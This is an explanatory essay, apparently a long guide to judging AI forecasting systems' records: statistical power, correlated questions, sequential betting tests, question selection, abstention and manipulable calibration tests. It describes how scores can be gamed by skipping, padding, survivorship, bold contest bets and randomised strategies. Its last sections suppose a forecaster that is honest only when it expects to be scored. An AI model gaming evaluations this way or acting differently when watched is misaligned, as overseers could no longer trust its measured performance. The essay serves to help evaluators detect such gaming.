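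When two forecasters agree more closely, the difference between their scores is less noisy but also smaller. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) separates the luck in a score from the penalty for a wrong probability. For the Brier score, that penalty is the squared error in the probability, as in the honesty formula, so a forecaster who is always 10 percentage points off scores only 0.01 worse, on average, than one who knows the true probabilities. Detecting that difference takes (2.8 / 0.1)² = 784 toss-up questions, or 3,136 if the forecaster is always 5 points off.

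These numbers matter most when a test finds no significant effect. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) tested whether AI models forecast better after deliberating, using 202 Metaculus questions and four set-ups. The smallest change in log score that the test could reliably detect was between 0.023 and 0.061, depending on the set-up. The three changes that were not significant measured 0.008 to 0.022, so the experiment could easily have missed real effects of that size.

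The claim "statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters" needs the same caution. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) applies the phrase to its own system, which scored 0.1076 against the superforecasters' 0.1110 on 498 questions (lower is better), with a p-value of 0.15. Those figures are compatible with anything from a superforecaster lead of about 0.003 to an AI lead of about 0.010. That range is fairly narrow, and the result is good for the system. The same p-value from 50 questions would have shown much less, because the range would have been much wider.

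Running a system several times on each question and averaging the answers reduces the noise from the model's own randomness. Only more questions can reduce the noise from the randomness of the events.

### Questions that share a cause

The calculations so far assume that the questions are unrelated, but one event often decides many of them. A forecaster who underestimates one party before an election will probably be wrong about the presidency, several Senate seats and the next cabinet. In early 2020, questions about school closures, air travel, share prices and the Olympics all depended on the pandemic.

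Suppose that questions come in groups of m, each group with a shared cause, and that the score differences within a group have correlation r. The number of questions needed grows by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r.

With ten linked questions per event and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. Matching 1,760 unrelated questions would therefore take about 4,900 linked ones, spread over some 490 separate events. A developer who reports only 1,760 linked questions has the equivalent of about 630 unrelated ones.

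Adding more questions about the same event soon stops helping. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, write the variance of a forecaster's measured accuracy, after T elections with N states each, as

σ²(1 − r)/(NT) + σ²r/T.

This is the design effect in another form. Adding states shrinks the first term, but only adding elections shrinks the second. At a correlation of 0.2, one election can never provide more information than 1/0.2 = 5 unrelated questions, even if the forecaster also predicts every county.

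Grimmer and colleagues calculated how long it would take to evaluate election forecasters. Someone who calls 75% of presidential elections correctly needs 24 of them, or 96 years, to have a 95% chance of a better record than a person flipping coins. Using state results helps somewhat. In a simulated world where FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model was exactly right, it took 14 to 22 elections to reliably distinguish the model's state-by-state Brier score from those of four rivals. The simulation also assumed that politics never changes, so the real wait would be longer.

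Links between questions are easy to overlook in AI benchmarks. One test set used by Alur and colleagues has 1,610 questions, but these come from 322 prediction markets with five forecast dates each, and all five forecasts on a market share one outcome. If the correlation within a market were 0.8, the set would carry about as much information as 380 unrelated questions. Miller found a larger effect on a reading test with many questions per passage, where accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error. The test's 9,622 questions therefore carried about as much information as 1,000 independent ones.

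A user can estimate the effect of correlation from the scores, using Miller's formula, which adds up the products of deviations for every pair of questions in a group. A simpler method is to average the score differences within each event and treat each event as a single observation. Either way, someone has to decide which questions belong together, and a shared cause that nobody thought of (such as a war that moves oil prices, elections and shipping at once) will leave the error bar too narrow.

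### Picking the best of many

The official will probably hear about a system because it came top of a ranking. Coming top takes both skill and luck, and luck plays a larger part when there are more entrants. Suppose 500 equally good systems each answer 300 questions, and each system's difference from the reference has the standard deviation of 0.15 per question assumed above. The standard error of each system's average difference is then 0.0087. If the systems' luck is independent, the best of the 500 will on average appear about three standard errors, or 0.026, better than it really is. Real systems often run on the same few models and make similar errors, which reduces this effect but doesn't eliminate it.

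A contest with few questions is an unreliable way to identify the best forecaster, even with fewer entrants. *Wisdom of the crowds forecasting the 2018 FIFA Men's World Cup* (2020) analysed a contest in which 57 people forecast 64 matches. It simulated the tournament many times, assuming that the winner's probabilities were exactly right. The winner came first in only 28% of the simulations, and would have needed about 576 matches to come first 95% of the time. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019), a simulation study by the mathematician David Aldous, similarly found that 100 questions are too few to identify the most accurate forecasters.

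The problem is worse when the answers to many questions depend on the same event. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster in 2023 who thinks the next US presidential election is a toss-up, but answers every question about 2025 as if one candidate were certain to win. Half the time the forecaster does very badly, but the other half it beats honest rivals on dozens of questions at once and has a good chance of topping the ranking.

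Someone who runs 500 tests at the 5% level should expect about 25 false alarms if none of the systems differs from the reference. The usual remedy is a stricter threshold. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here giving 0.0001. This limits the chance of even one false alarm to 5%, but detecting a true difference of 0.01 with 80% power then takes about 5,000 unrelated questions instead of 1,760. Retesting only the top-ranked system on new questions often takes less work. The ordinary threshold applies because the second test involves only one system, and much of a lucky lead should disappear on the new questions.

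### Checking a record while it grows

People check a forecasting record as it grows, but ordinary significance tests assume that the number of questions was fixed in advance. Each extra check increases the chance that a difference due to luck will appear significant. Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, simulated pairs of equally good forecasters over 600 questions and applied a standard t-test at the 5% level. When they also tested after 150, 300 and 450 questions, and stopped as soon as a result was significant, they found a false difference 12% of the time.

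A bet can test the claim that forecaster P is at least as good as forecaster Q. A bettor who doubts the claim starts with 1 unit of money. Under the Brier score, P has the better expected score on a question if the true probability is closer to P's forecast than to Q's. The claim therefore implies that the true probability is either at the midpoint between the two forecasts, k, or on P's side of it. The bettor bets at odds set by k and chooses a probability b on Q's side of it. The bettor's money is multiplied by b/k if the event happens and by (1 − b)/(1 − k) if it does not. If the true probability is exactly k, the expected multiplier is k(b/k) + (1 − k)(1 − b)/(1 − k) = 1. If the true probability is closer to P's forecast, the expected multiplier is below 1, so the bettor can expect to make money only if the claim is false.

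*Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) lists forecasts for the seven games of baseball's 2019 World Series, which can serve as an example. P and Q are probabilities of a Washington Nationals win, with P from FiveThirtyEight and Q implied by Las Vegas betting odds. The bettor sets b halfway between the midpoint and Q, as Henzi and Ziegel did in a study of rain forecasts.

| Game | FiveThirtyEight | Vegas | Midpoint (k) | Bettor (b) | Nationals won | Multiplier | Money so far |
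|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.9% | 34.9% | 36.40% | 35.65% | Yes | 0.979 | 0.979 |
| 2 | 41.0% | 37.7% | 39.35% | 38.53% | Yes | 0.979 | 0.959 |
| 3 | 52.7% | 41.0% | 46.85% | 43.93% | No | 1.055 | 1.012 |
| 4 | 58.7% | 50.7% | 54.70% | 52.70% | No | 1.044 | 1.056 |
| 5 | 37.3% | 33.7% | 35.50% | 34.60% | No | 1.014 | 1.071 |
| 6 | 40.5% | 37.4% | 38.95% | 38.18% | Yes | 0.980 | 1.050 |
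| 7 | 48.5% | 43.1% | 45.80% | 44.45% | Yes | 0.971 | 1.019 |

The money so far is the test statistic, which statisticians call an e-value. If the claim is true, the chance that it will ever reach 20 is at most 1 in 20, by Ville's inequality. An analyst can therefore check after every game and reject the claim at the 5% level as soon as the total reaches 20. After seven games it is 1.02, which is not evidence either way. Vegas did have the better Brier score over the series, 0.295 to 0.302, although both would have done better by forecasting 50% every time.

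It takes many games to tell which of two forecasters this similar is better. If they were always 5 points apart on near toss-ups, and Vegas was exactly right, it would take roughly 3,200 games for the bettor's money to grow to 20. Choe and Ramdas compared the two on 25,165 real games from 2010 to 2019 using a related method called a confidence sequence. It recalculates an interval for the average difference after each game, with a 95% chance that all the intervals contain the true value at the time. From about the 10,000th game onwards, the interval favoured Vegas.

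The betting test doesn't assume that the games are independent or that either forecaster's skill stays constant. It requires the bettor to fix b before the outcome is known and to settle each bet before placing the next. AI records often break the second condition because hundreds of questions are open at once. For forecasts that resolve a fixed number of steps later, Henzi and Ziegel divide the record into separate sequences in which each bet is settled before the next, then average the results, which loses some power. Ten questions that one election will settle can be treated as a single bet whose multiplier is the average of their ten multipliers.

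The claim under test is also strong, because it says that P is at least as good as Q on every question, so rejecting it shows only that Q was better on some questions. Choe and Ramdas describe a forecaster who is slightly better than a rival on every seventh day and much worse on the other six. A powerful enough test will eventually reject the claim that the rival is always at least as good, though nobody should prefer this forecaster. Their own method tests which forecaster is better on average, which is usually what a buyer wants to know. It requires scores with a fixed limit, so it works directly with the Brier score but not with the log score, which has to be cut off at some value or rescaled first.

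*Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) extends these methods to testing a single forecaster's calibration, using e-values. *Sequential model confidence sets* (2024) extends them to many forecasters at once by keeping a list of those that could still be the best, and its case studies include forecasts of Covid-19 deaths. All these methods have less power than a test with a fixed number of questions, so they are worth using when people will check the record repeatedly.

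### Combining a record with what was known before

A significance test doesn't tell the official how good the system probably is. That also depends on how good such systems usually are. Let θ be the system's true average advantage over the reference in Brier score, on questions like those in the record. Suppose that before seeing the record, the official's belief about θ is a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation t. The record then supplies n unrelated questions with an average advantage of D and a per-question standard deviation of s. Bayes' rule gives a new bell curve centred on

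D × n / (n + s²/t²).

The prior belief carries as much weight as s²/t² questions, which is 225 if we assume s = 0.15 and t = 0.01. A t of 0.01 would suit a fairly sceptical official who knows that few systems on ForecastBench have clearly beaten the market price.

Suppose the system leads by 0.02 on 300 questions, which is statistically significant (p ≈ 0.02). The best estimate of its true advantage is 0.02 × 300/525 = 0.011, a little over half the measured lead, and the probability that it is better than the reference is about 96%. If the 300 questions came in groups with a design effect of 2.8, they would provide only as much information as 107 unrelated questions. The estimate would fall to 0.006 and the probability to 78%. With 3,000 unrelated questions and the same lead, the estimate would be 0.019, so the official's initial scepticism would hardly affect it.

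This calculation also corrects for the luck of a top-ranked system, if the prior describes the whole field that system came from. An official who bases the prior on the advertised successes of a few famous systems will correct too little.

However large n becomes, the calculation only estimates θ, the advantage on questions of the same kind. Miller explicitly treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger population, and the error bar refers to that population. The official's question about a new pathogen comes from outside it. Suppose the advantage on such questions is θ plus an unknown shift, and the official's belief about the shift is centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.03 (again assumed). After the 300 unrelated questions, the probability that the system beats the reference on the new kind of question is about 65%. It would still be about 65% if the developer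 added a million more questions of the old kind and they confirmed an advantage of exactly 0.011. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty is about the shift, and only resolved questions of the new kind, or knowledge of how the two kinds are related, can reduce it.

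## Checking who chose the questions

An error bar describes how a system would do on more questions like those in its record. If the developer picked those questions, the ministry official may never ask one like them. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, a forecaster gets its best expected score on each question by answering honestly, but an honest forecaster can still improve its average a great deal by choosing which questions to answer.

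Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, worked out which questions a forecaster should skip to protect their average Brier score, where lower is better. A forecaster who knows an event's probability q and reports it expects a score of q(1 − q), which is highest at 50%. Suppose their average so far is 0.16, which is 0.2 × 0.8. Answering any question with a probability between 20% and 80% then worsens their expected average, even if they know the probability exactly. A forecast between 40% and 60% is certain to worsen the average, because even the better of the two possible scores is above 0.4² = 0.16.

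### Padding with easy questions

A developer who can't avoid hard questions can offset their effect on the average score by adding many easy ones. Suppose a system assigns 50% to each of 100 toss-ups, for a Brier score of 0.25, and 1% to each of 900 events that have a 1% chance of happening. Its expected score on each of the 900 is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, so its expected average over all 1,000 questions is (25 + 8.91)/1,000 = 0.034. That looks excellent, although the system has no information beyond how rare some kinds of event are.

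A skill score may not reveal the padding. About 59 of the 1,000 events will happen, and a constant forecast of 5.9% would score 0.0555. Measured against that forecast, the padded record has a skill of 0.39, because telling rare events from toss-ups counts as discrimination in Murphy's formula. The skill falls to zero only against a reference forecast that also separates the two, as a market price usually would.

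A question set can be padded with easy questions without anyone intending it. Dominus found that half of ForecastBench's market questions had a price within 5 percentage points of 0 or 100%. The original question set was also a poor match for a health ministry's needs. In a breakdown by Karger and colleagues, which Paleka and colleagues reproduce, 3,353 of its 6,402 questions were about security and defence and 297 were about healthcare and biology. Of the healthcare and biology questions, 215 came from Wikipedia templates on slow-changing facts, such as whether a vaccine for a given disease will exist by a given date.

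Selection can also make a forecaster look worse than it is. Critics described the Metaculus crowd's forecasts about AI as "near chance", citing a Brier score of 0.237. Metaculus staff, who have an interest in the matter, replied that this score covered only some of the questions, and that the score on all 64 resolved yes/no questions about AI was 0.207. A perfectly calibrated forecaster should expect a score worse than 0.207 on any event with a probability between 30% and 70%. In the staff's simulation, a perfectly calibrated crowd would have scored worse than 0.207 on these 64 questions nearly a quarter of the time.

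The usual remedy is to score each forecast relative to other forecasts on the same question. But averaging these relative scores can give good forecasters a reason to skip questions. If the crowd says 5% and a forecaster knows that the event won't happen, the forecaster gains only 0.0025 by saying 0%. Sempere and Lawsen observe that good forecasters tend to lead the crowd by 0.05 or more on average, so this correct forecast would lower their average lead. Adding up the leads instead of averaging them removes the incentive to skip, because every small gain then raises the total.

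Summed scores have their own weakness when the platform compares a forecaster with the average score of the other participants. Suppose two others say 60% and 100%. If the event happens, their Brier scores average 0.08, and someone who copies their mean forecast of 80% scores 0.04. If it doesn't happen, they average 0.68 and the copier scores 0.64. The copier does 0.04 better either way and can add to their total by doing the same on every question. Comparing forecasters with the crowd's combined forecast, as ForecastBench does with the market price, removes the copier's gain.

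Relative scores are harder to calculate when forecasters have answered different questions. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger describe in *How well can large language models predict the future?* how ForecastBench scores forecasts of public statistics, which have no market price. The method treats each score as the sum of one number for the forecaster and one for the question's difficulty, and estimates both from questions that several forecasters answered. GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters had no questions in common, so the method could compare them only indirectly, through other models' scores.

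Even a relative score depends somewhat on the mix of questions. Dominus found that entries did best against the market on questions where the market's price was least certain. Relative scores differed by 0.035 between the most and least certain groups of questions, twice the superforecasters' lead over the market. Correcting for this changed the superforecasters' result by only 0.0006, but a developer free to choose the questions could exploit it by picking more of those where the market is uncertain.

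The official can avoid most of these problems by choosing the questions. The ministry could write 200 questions about outbreaks, vaccine approvals and hospital capacity, select 100 at random, and require an answer to each before a deadline. This means writing clear questions, waiting for them to resolve and accepting a small sample. With 100 questions and the spread of scores assumed earlier, the ministry can reliably detect only score differences of about 0.04 or more.

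### Opposite errors that cancel

A subtler kind of padding can distort calibration charts. Suppose a system gives a probability of 80% to each of 100 questions about epidemics, and 60 resolve Yes. It also gives 80% to each of 100 questions about sport, and all of them resolve Yes. In total, 160 of the 200 questions resolve Yes, so the 80% bin looks perfect, even though the system was overconfident by 20 percentage points on epidemics and underconfident by 20 on sport.

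The Brier score for the whole bin is 0.16, the same as for a forecaster who was calibrated on both subjects. On the epidemic questions alone it is (0.8 − 0.6)² + 0.24 = 0.28, worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. On the sport questions it is 0.04. A developer who noticed the overconfidence about epidemics could make the chart look calibrated by adding sport questions, without changing any epidemic forecast.

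Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, warn that the standard decompositions suit repeated forecasts of one kind of event, such as rain, and do not readily apply to a mixture of topics and time horizons. Reporting each subgroup separately addresses this but makes each estimate less precise. With 100 questions forecast at 80%, the standard error of the observed frequency is 4 points, so an error of 20 points stands out. With 10 questions it is nearly 13 points, and the same error could easily be luck. Someone who tests 20 subgroups at the 5% level should also expect one false alarm. The official should therefore name the few subgroups that matter before seeing the results, which also stops the developer from defining them to its own advantage.

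### Skipping questions and answering late

A benchmark can discourage forecasters from skipping questions by filling in the missing answers. ForecastBench requires an entry to cover at least 95% of the questions to appear on the leaderboard, and counts each missing forecast as 50%. A skipped question therefore gets a squared error of 0.25, and a forecaster who knows the probability and reports it honestly can expect to do at least as well by answering.

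The rule is harsh on technical failures. If an entry loses 5% of its answers to a server fault, all on questions where it would have scored 0.0099, its average rises by 0.012, which is two-thirds of the superforecasters' lead over the market. Sempere and Lawsen suggest the gentler option of filling gaps with the crowd's median forecast. A system that never answered would then get the same score as the crowd, so readers would also need to see what share of the questions a system answered.

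A forecaster can also answer every question but improve its score by waiting until the answer is nearly clear. Some platforms average a forecaster's score over the days from its first forecast to the close. On a 100-day question that resolves Yes, a forecaster that says 70% for 90 days and 95% for the last ten scores 0.081. One that says nothing until the last ten days, then says 95%, gets a better score of 0.0025. A common deadline is a simple remedy, and ForecastBench and the Metaculus bot contests both impose one. But it doesn't test how well a system updates its forecasts as news arrives.

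Trying to correct for time can make matters worse. In 2021, Good Judgment Open and several other platforms multiplied a forecaster's score by the share of a question's life during which the forecaster had a forecast in place. Sempere and Lawsen showed that this made the score improper. In their example, an event has a 10% chance of happening at the two-week mark, and otherwise the question resolves No after a year. If the event happens, the forecast p for the first two weeks determines the whole score. If it doesn't, those weeks are only 2/52 of the total, and the forecaster can say 0% for the rest. The expected score is

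0.1(1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52)p²,

which is lowest at p = 74%. A forecaster who honestly said 10% would expect 0.081, against 0.026 for one who said 74%. The remedy is to weight every day by the question's planned length, so that a question settled after two weeks counts for only 2/52 of a full one. Sempere and Lawsen note that this confuses users, who see a correct early call earn very little.

The date when someone reads the record matters for the same reason. Suppose 100 questions ask whether various events will happen by the end of 2030. Thirty of the events eventually happen, ten of them by 2027. In 2027, only those ten questions have resolved, all as Yes. A forecaster who said 90% every time has a Brier score of 0.01 at that point, and one who said 30% has 0.49. At the end of 2030, their scores will be 0.57 and 0.21. The official can avoid this error by scoring only questions whose deadlines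 have passed, though this means waiting.

### When abstention deserves credit

Declining to answer can be legitimate. Computer scientists study it as selective prediction, an idea that *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* traces to work by Chow in 1970.

One part of a selective predictor produces an answer, and another decides whether to release it, usually by checking whether a confidence score passes a threshold. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) gives the standard definitions. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and risk is its average loss on those questions. A stricter threshold lowers coverage, and it also lowers risk if the confidence scores are informative.

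A low risk therefore means little without the coverage. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) adjusts one method's threshold until it answers the same share of questions as the method it is compared with. The ability to pick the right questions also varies by subject. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), the small model Qwen-7B checked its own answers, and the result was used as a confidence score. At 80% coverage on a science test, the error rate was 27.1% with this score and 36.9% with a score based on the average probability of the answer's words. On a test of truthfulness the gap was smaller, 39.5% against 44.4%, and another simple score did better than the self-check.

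A user can combine risk and coverage in one number by deciding how bad a wrong answer is. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), a right answer scores 1 − τ, a wrong one scores −τ, and an abstention scores 0. The average score per question is coverage × (1 − risk − τ). With τ = 0.8, a system that answers half the questions and gets 10% of those wrong scores 0.05. One that answers everything and gets 25% wrong scores −0.05, and one that never answers scores 0.

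Forecasting needs a different measure, because an event can be uncertain even to a forecaster who knows all there is to know. If the event's probability is q, that forecaster's expected Brier score is q(1 − q), which is highest for toss-ups. A system that declines every toss-up therefore lowers its average score by avoiding error that no rival could have reduced. The official needs to know whether another forecaster would have done better on the declined questions.

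Suppose the official sends the questions the system doesn't answer to a human panel. The combined record then beats the panel's own by the system's coverage times its average lead on the questions it answered. If the system answers 60% of the questions and leads by 0.02 on them, the gain is 0.012. If it would have trailed the panel by 0.03 on the other 40%, answering everything would have reduced the gain to zero, so the whole gain here comes from leaving those questions to the panel. A system that answers only 10% of the questions, with a lead of 0.05, adds 0.005.

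The system deserves this credit for abstaining only if it records each abstention before the outcome is known and follows the same rule in use as in the test. Measuring the credit requires the panel to forecast the questions the system answers as well, at least during the test. An abstention is worth less if the official has no panel to consult, though it may still be better than an unsupported forecast of 15%.

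### Publishing only the survivors

An old scam produces a perfect record without any foresight. The scammer writes to 1,024 people, telling half that a share will rise and half that it will fall, then does the same with only those who received the correct forecast. After ten rounds, one person has received ten correct forecasts in a row, each before the outcome, and the scammer offers to sell that person the eleventh.

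A developer can do much the same by running many copies of a system with different prompts and publishing the best one, perhaps without meaning to deceive. If 1,024 copies independently guess at random on ten yes-or-no questions, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets all ten right. Readers of a public leaderboard can count the entrants and correct for luck, but they can't correct for copies they never hear about. Sempere and Lawsen point out that human forecasters who enter several competitions can likewise choose which results to publicise.

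The trading profits that AI companies reported in 2026 raise this problem. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, one founder says an AI turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. Another says a system was beating the stock market by 25%. The blogger believes both but says the stock-market result could be luck.

The Kalshi claim would be strong evidence if someone had picked out the account in advance. It implies a 57,000-fold gain, and by Ville's inequality the chance of ever achieving that with bets at fair odds is at most 1 in 57,000. But the blogger noticed the founder after the success, and does not say how many other accounts or systems had failed. The post also includes no audit to show whether anyone added money along the way. A full list of bets would help a great deal, since a profit spread over thousands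 of small bets is much harder to attribute to luck than one from a few large bets.

Even a genuine profit would not answer the official's question, because the AI chose which markets to bet on. Finding mispriced contracts takes skill, but a trader can ignore every market where it has no advantage. The founder also said the AI had already taken most of the easy money on Kalshi.

Developers can remedy survivorship bias by registering every forecast from every version before the outcome is known. ForecastBench accepts no forecasts made after the fact, and the Forecasting Research Institute promises in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench* to publish an entry's resolved forecasts from day 14. But some entries are anonymous, so outsiders can't tell how many attempts one developer made. Full registration would require developers to identify themselves and disclose their failures,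 and traders would risk giving away forecasts they could have sold or bet on.

### Contests that reward bold bets

A contest gives forecasters a reason to misreport even when they all answer the same questions. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with one event whose true probability is 50%. Alice says 50%, Bob says 90% and Charlie says 10%. Bob scores best if the event happens and Charlie scores best if it doesn't, so Alice can't win, although she is the only one who is right. If she said 100% or 0%, she would win half the time.

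This incentive weakens as the number of questions grows, but it remains considerable in small contests. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a five-question contest between a perfect forecaster and 30 others. The perfect forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when honest, 16.2% when it distorted one forecast, and 17.3% when it distorted two. In contests with more than about ten questions, distorting a single forecast helped much less. People do exploit such incentives. The winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games said that he modelled both the games and his rivals' likely entries, then searched for the submission most likely to win a prize.

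Linked questions preserve the incentive to make bold forecasts however many there are, as the example of the toss-up election showed. Paleka and colleagues calculate the scores when a hidden fair coin determines whether a long series of flips will come up heads two-thirds or one-third of the time. An honest forecaster says 50% on every flip and has a log score of −0.69 per flip. A forecaster who bets on the hidden coin and says 67% every time averages −0.64 if right and −0.87 if wrong. The bettor does worse on average, at −0.75, but over a long series it almost always beats the honest forecaster if it guessed the hidden coin correctly. An AI developer who keeps whichever version wins may select for this boldness without knowing it.

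Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods, with new forecasting dates as well as new questions, so that no single hidden event affects them all. A bettor with an even chance of success in each period would succeed in all four of four periods only one time in 16. This too takes time, and a shock such as a pandemic could still affect several periods.

Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, changed the prize instead. They proved that no contest that picks its winner by a fixed rule, without chance, can always make honesty strictly the best strategy. Their alternative is a lottery. With n forecasters, and R defined as 1 minus the Brier score, each forecaster's chance of winning is

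1/n + (1/n)(own R − average R of the others).

These chances always add up to 1. A forecaster can't affect the others' scores, so the way to maximise its own chance is to maximise its expected R, which a proper rule makes the same as being honest. In the example with Alice, the lottery has this effect:

| Forecaster | Forecast | Chance of winning if the top score wins | Chance of winning in the lottery |
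|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 50% | 0% | 38.7% |
| Bob | 90% | 50% | 30.7% |
| Charlie | 10% | 50% | 30.7% |

Alice is now the most likely winner, but her chance of winning is still below half. When there are many events, Witkowski and colleagues hold a separate lottery for each one and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of events grows, the best forecaster's chance of winning the prize approaches 100%, provided the events are independent, which AI benchmark questions often are not.

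The main drawback is the number of events required. Frongillo and colleagues calculate that, with 100 forecasters, the original guarantee needs on the order of a million events to select one whose Brier score is within 0.1 of the best. They prove that this number grows roughly in proportion to the number of forecasters, whereas the original analysis implied that it grows with the square. They also propose a method that needs far fewer events. It makes forecasters' chances of winning change only gradually with their scores, and honesty is then nearly, but not exactly, the best strategy. But a tolerance of 0.1 is far too loose for comparing leading AI systems, which often differ by 0.01 or 0.02, and a tolerance of 0.01 would require about 100 times as many events.

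A simpler remedy is to avoid a single large prize. Metaculus divides its tournament prize pools among forecasters according to how much and how accurately they forecast. Coming first still brings publicity, which may be worth more to an AI company than the money. Sempere and Lawsen suggest keeping the winners anonymous, but a company that enters a contest to advertise its system would then have little reason to take part.

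## Testing a forecaster that wants to pass the test

If an official writes the questions and requires an answer to each one, a forecaster has few ways to pass by being selective about what it predicts. It can still choose its answers to pass, whatever it believes. Good scoring will expose such a forecaster if it knows nothing about the events, but not if it knows a lot and is honest only when it expects to be scored.

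### Calibration without knowledge

A tester can check a forecaster's calibration without a theory of how the events come about. In 1982 the statistician Philip Dawid proved that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities and reports them will, in the long run, be calibrated with probability 1, whatever process generates the events. A true expert will therefore pass the test, but so can a forecaster with no knowledge. Pomatto's *Calibration and Approachability* describes a 1998 proof by Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra that such a forecaster, if allowed to randomise, can be calibrated to any desired precision on every possible sequence of outcomes.

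Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, describe a simpler trick for passing a weaker test that only compares the average forecast with the overall frequency of events. The forecaster says 100% when its forecasts so far add up to less than the number of events that have happened, 0% when they add up to more, and 50% when the two are equal. The two totals never differ by more than half an event, so after 100 questions the average forecast is within half a percentage point of the observed frequency.

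A proper calibration test is harder to game because it checks each stated probability separately. No fixed forecasting rule is guaranteed to pass, since events might never occur when the rule gives 75% and always occur when it gives 25%. A forecaster can remove this danger by randomising its forecasts, provided the outcome doesn't depend on the random draw.

Pomatto describes a version with only two permitted forecasts, 25% and 75%, and a coarse standard to match. At least half of the events given 75% should happen, and at most half of those given 25%. The forecaster keeps two running totals:

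- D rises by ½ when an event given 75% fails to happen, and falls by ½ when it happens.
- E rises by ½ when an event given 25% happens, and falls by ½ when it doesn't.

If D is zero or below, the forecaster forecasts 75%. If D is positive but E is zero or below, it forecasts 25%. If both are positive, it forecasts 25% with probability D/(D + E) and 75% otherwise. The eight rounds below illustrate this with made-up outcomes and random draws.

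| Round | Chance of saying 25% | Forecast | Event happened | D afterwards | E afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 75% | No | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 25% | Yes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 75% | No | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2/3 | 25% | No | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 25% | Yes | 1 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 2/3 | 75% | Yes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 1/2 | 25% | No | 0.5 | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | 25% | No | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Of the five events given 25%, two happened, which meets the standard. Of the three given 75%, only one did, which doesn't yet. To see why the shortfall fades, add the squares of D and E, counting a negative total as zero. When both are positive and the next event happens, the square of E grows by E + ¼ if the forecast was 25%, and the square of D changes by −D + ¼ if it was 75%. The average change is

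E × D/(D + E) − D × E/(D + E) + ¼ = ¼.

If the event doesn't happen, the signs swap and the first two terms cancel again. When at most one total is positive, the rule leaves that total unchanged, so the sum again grows by at most ¼. After T rounds, the sum's expected value is at most T/4, and the typical shortfall per question is at most 1/(2√T). This bound is 5 percentage points after 100 questions and half a point after 10,000. The forecaster never needs to know what the questions are about.

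### Why a cleverer test does not help

A forecaster that doesn't know the process that generates the outcomes can also pass calibration checks on subgroups, such as questions about epidemics or questions asked just after a war began. Lehrer (2001), in *Any Inspection is Manipulable*, proved that such a forecaster can pass any countable list of these checks at once with a single forecasting scheme. Keeping the choice of check secret doesn't help much. If the inspector draws it at random from a distribution that the forecaster knows, the forecaster can still pass almost every check that might come up.

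Alvaro Sandroni's 2003 theorem applies to more than calibration tests. Suppose a test reaches its verdict in finite time and passes a true expert with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever the true process. Then a forecaster who knows nothing about that process can pass with a probability as close to 1 − ε as it likes, on every sequence of outcomes. For example, if a test passes true experts 95% of the time, an ignorant forecaster with the right strategy can pass it practically 95% of the time.

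The proof treats the test as a game. The forecaster picks a theory, which is a complete set of probabilities for the whole sequence, and an opponent called Nature picks the process that generates the events. The forecaster's payoff is its chance of passing. If Nature had to reveal its process first, the forecaster could report that process and pass with probability at least 1 − ε, because the test passes a forecaster who reports the true process with at least that probability. By the minimax theorem, a player who may randomise does essentially as well moving first as moving second in a game of this type. The forecaster can therefore choose a theory at random from a suitable distribution and pass with probability nearly 1 − ε, whatever process Nature picks. The finite deadline ensures that the game meets a technical condition of the minimax theorem.

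One of Pomatto's examples shows such a mixture. A tester passes anyone who gave the actual sequence of outcomes a higher probability than a benchmark did. Suppose the test has ten yes-or-no questions and the benchmark is a fair coin, which gives each of the 1,024 possible sequences a probability of 1/1,024. An ignorant forecaster can pick one sequence at random, give it a probability of zero, and give each of the others 1/1,023. It fails only if the sequence it picked occurs, so its chance of passing is 1,023 in 1,024 whatever the outcomes are. This works because passing doesn't depend on how much the forecaster beats the benchmark by. On the log score, it beats the benchmark by only about 0.001 over all ten questions when it passes, and loses to it by an infinite amount when it fails.

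Collecting more data does not solve the tester's problem. Olszewski and Sandroni proved a similar result for tests with no fixed deadline, as long as they base any rejection on the outcomes and forecasts so far. *Many Inspections Are Manipulable* (Shmaya, 2008) extended it to tests that use an infinite record of period-by-period forecasts. The theorem covers every Borel test function, which includes any that a tester could describe in practice. Shmaya also showed that tests outside this class can resist manipulation, but their existence depends on the axiom of choice and nobody could run one.

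These theorems assume that the forecaster knows the test, or at least how the tester will choose it. Most of them also prove only that a strategy for passing exists, without giving a way to find it. The calibration algorithm is a worrying exception because anyone can run it by hand, using coin flips for randomness.

### Ways out and what they cost

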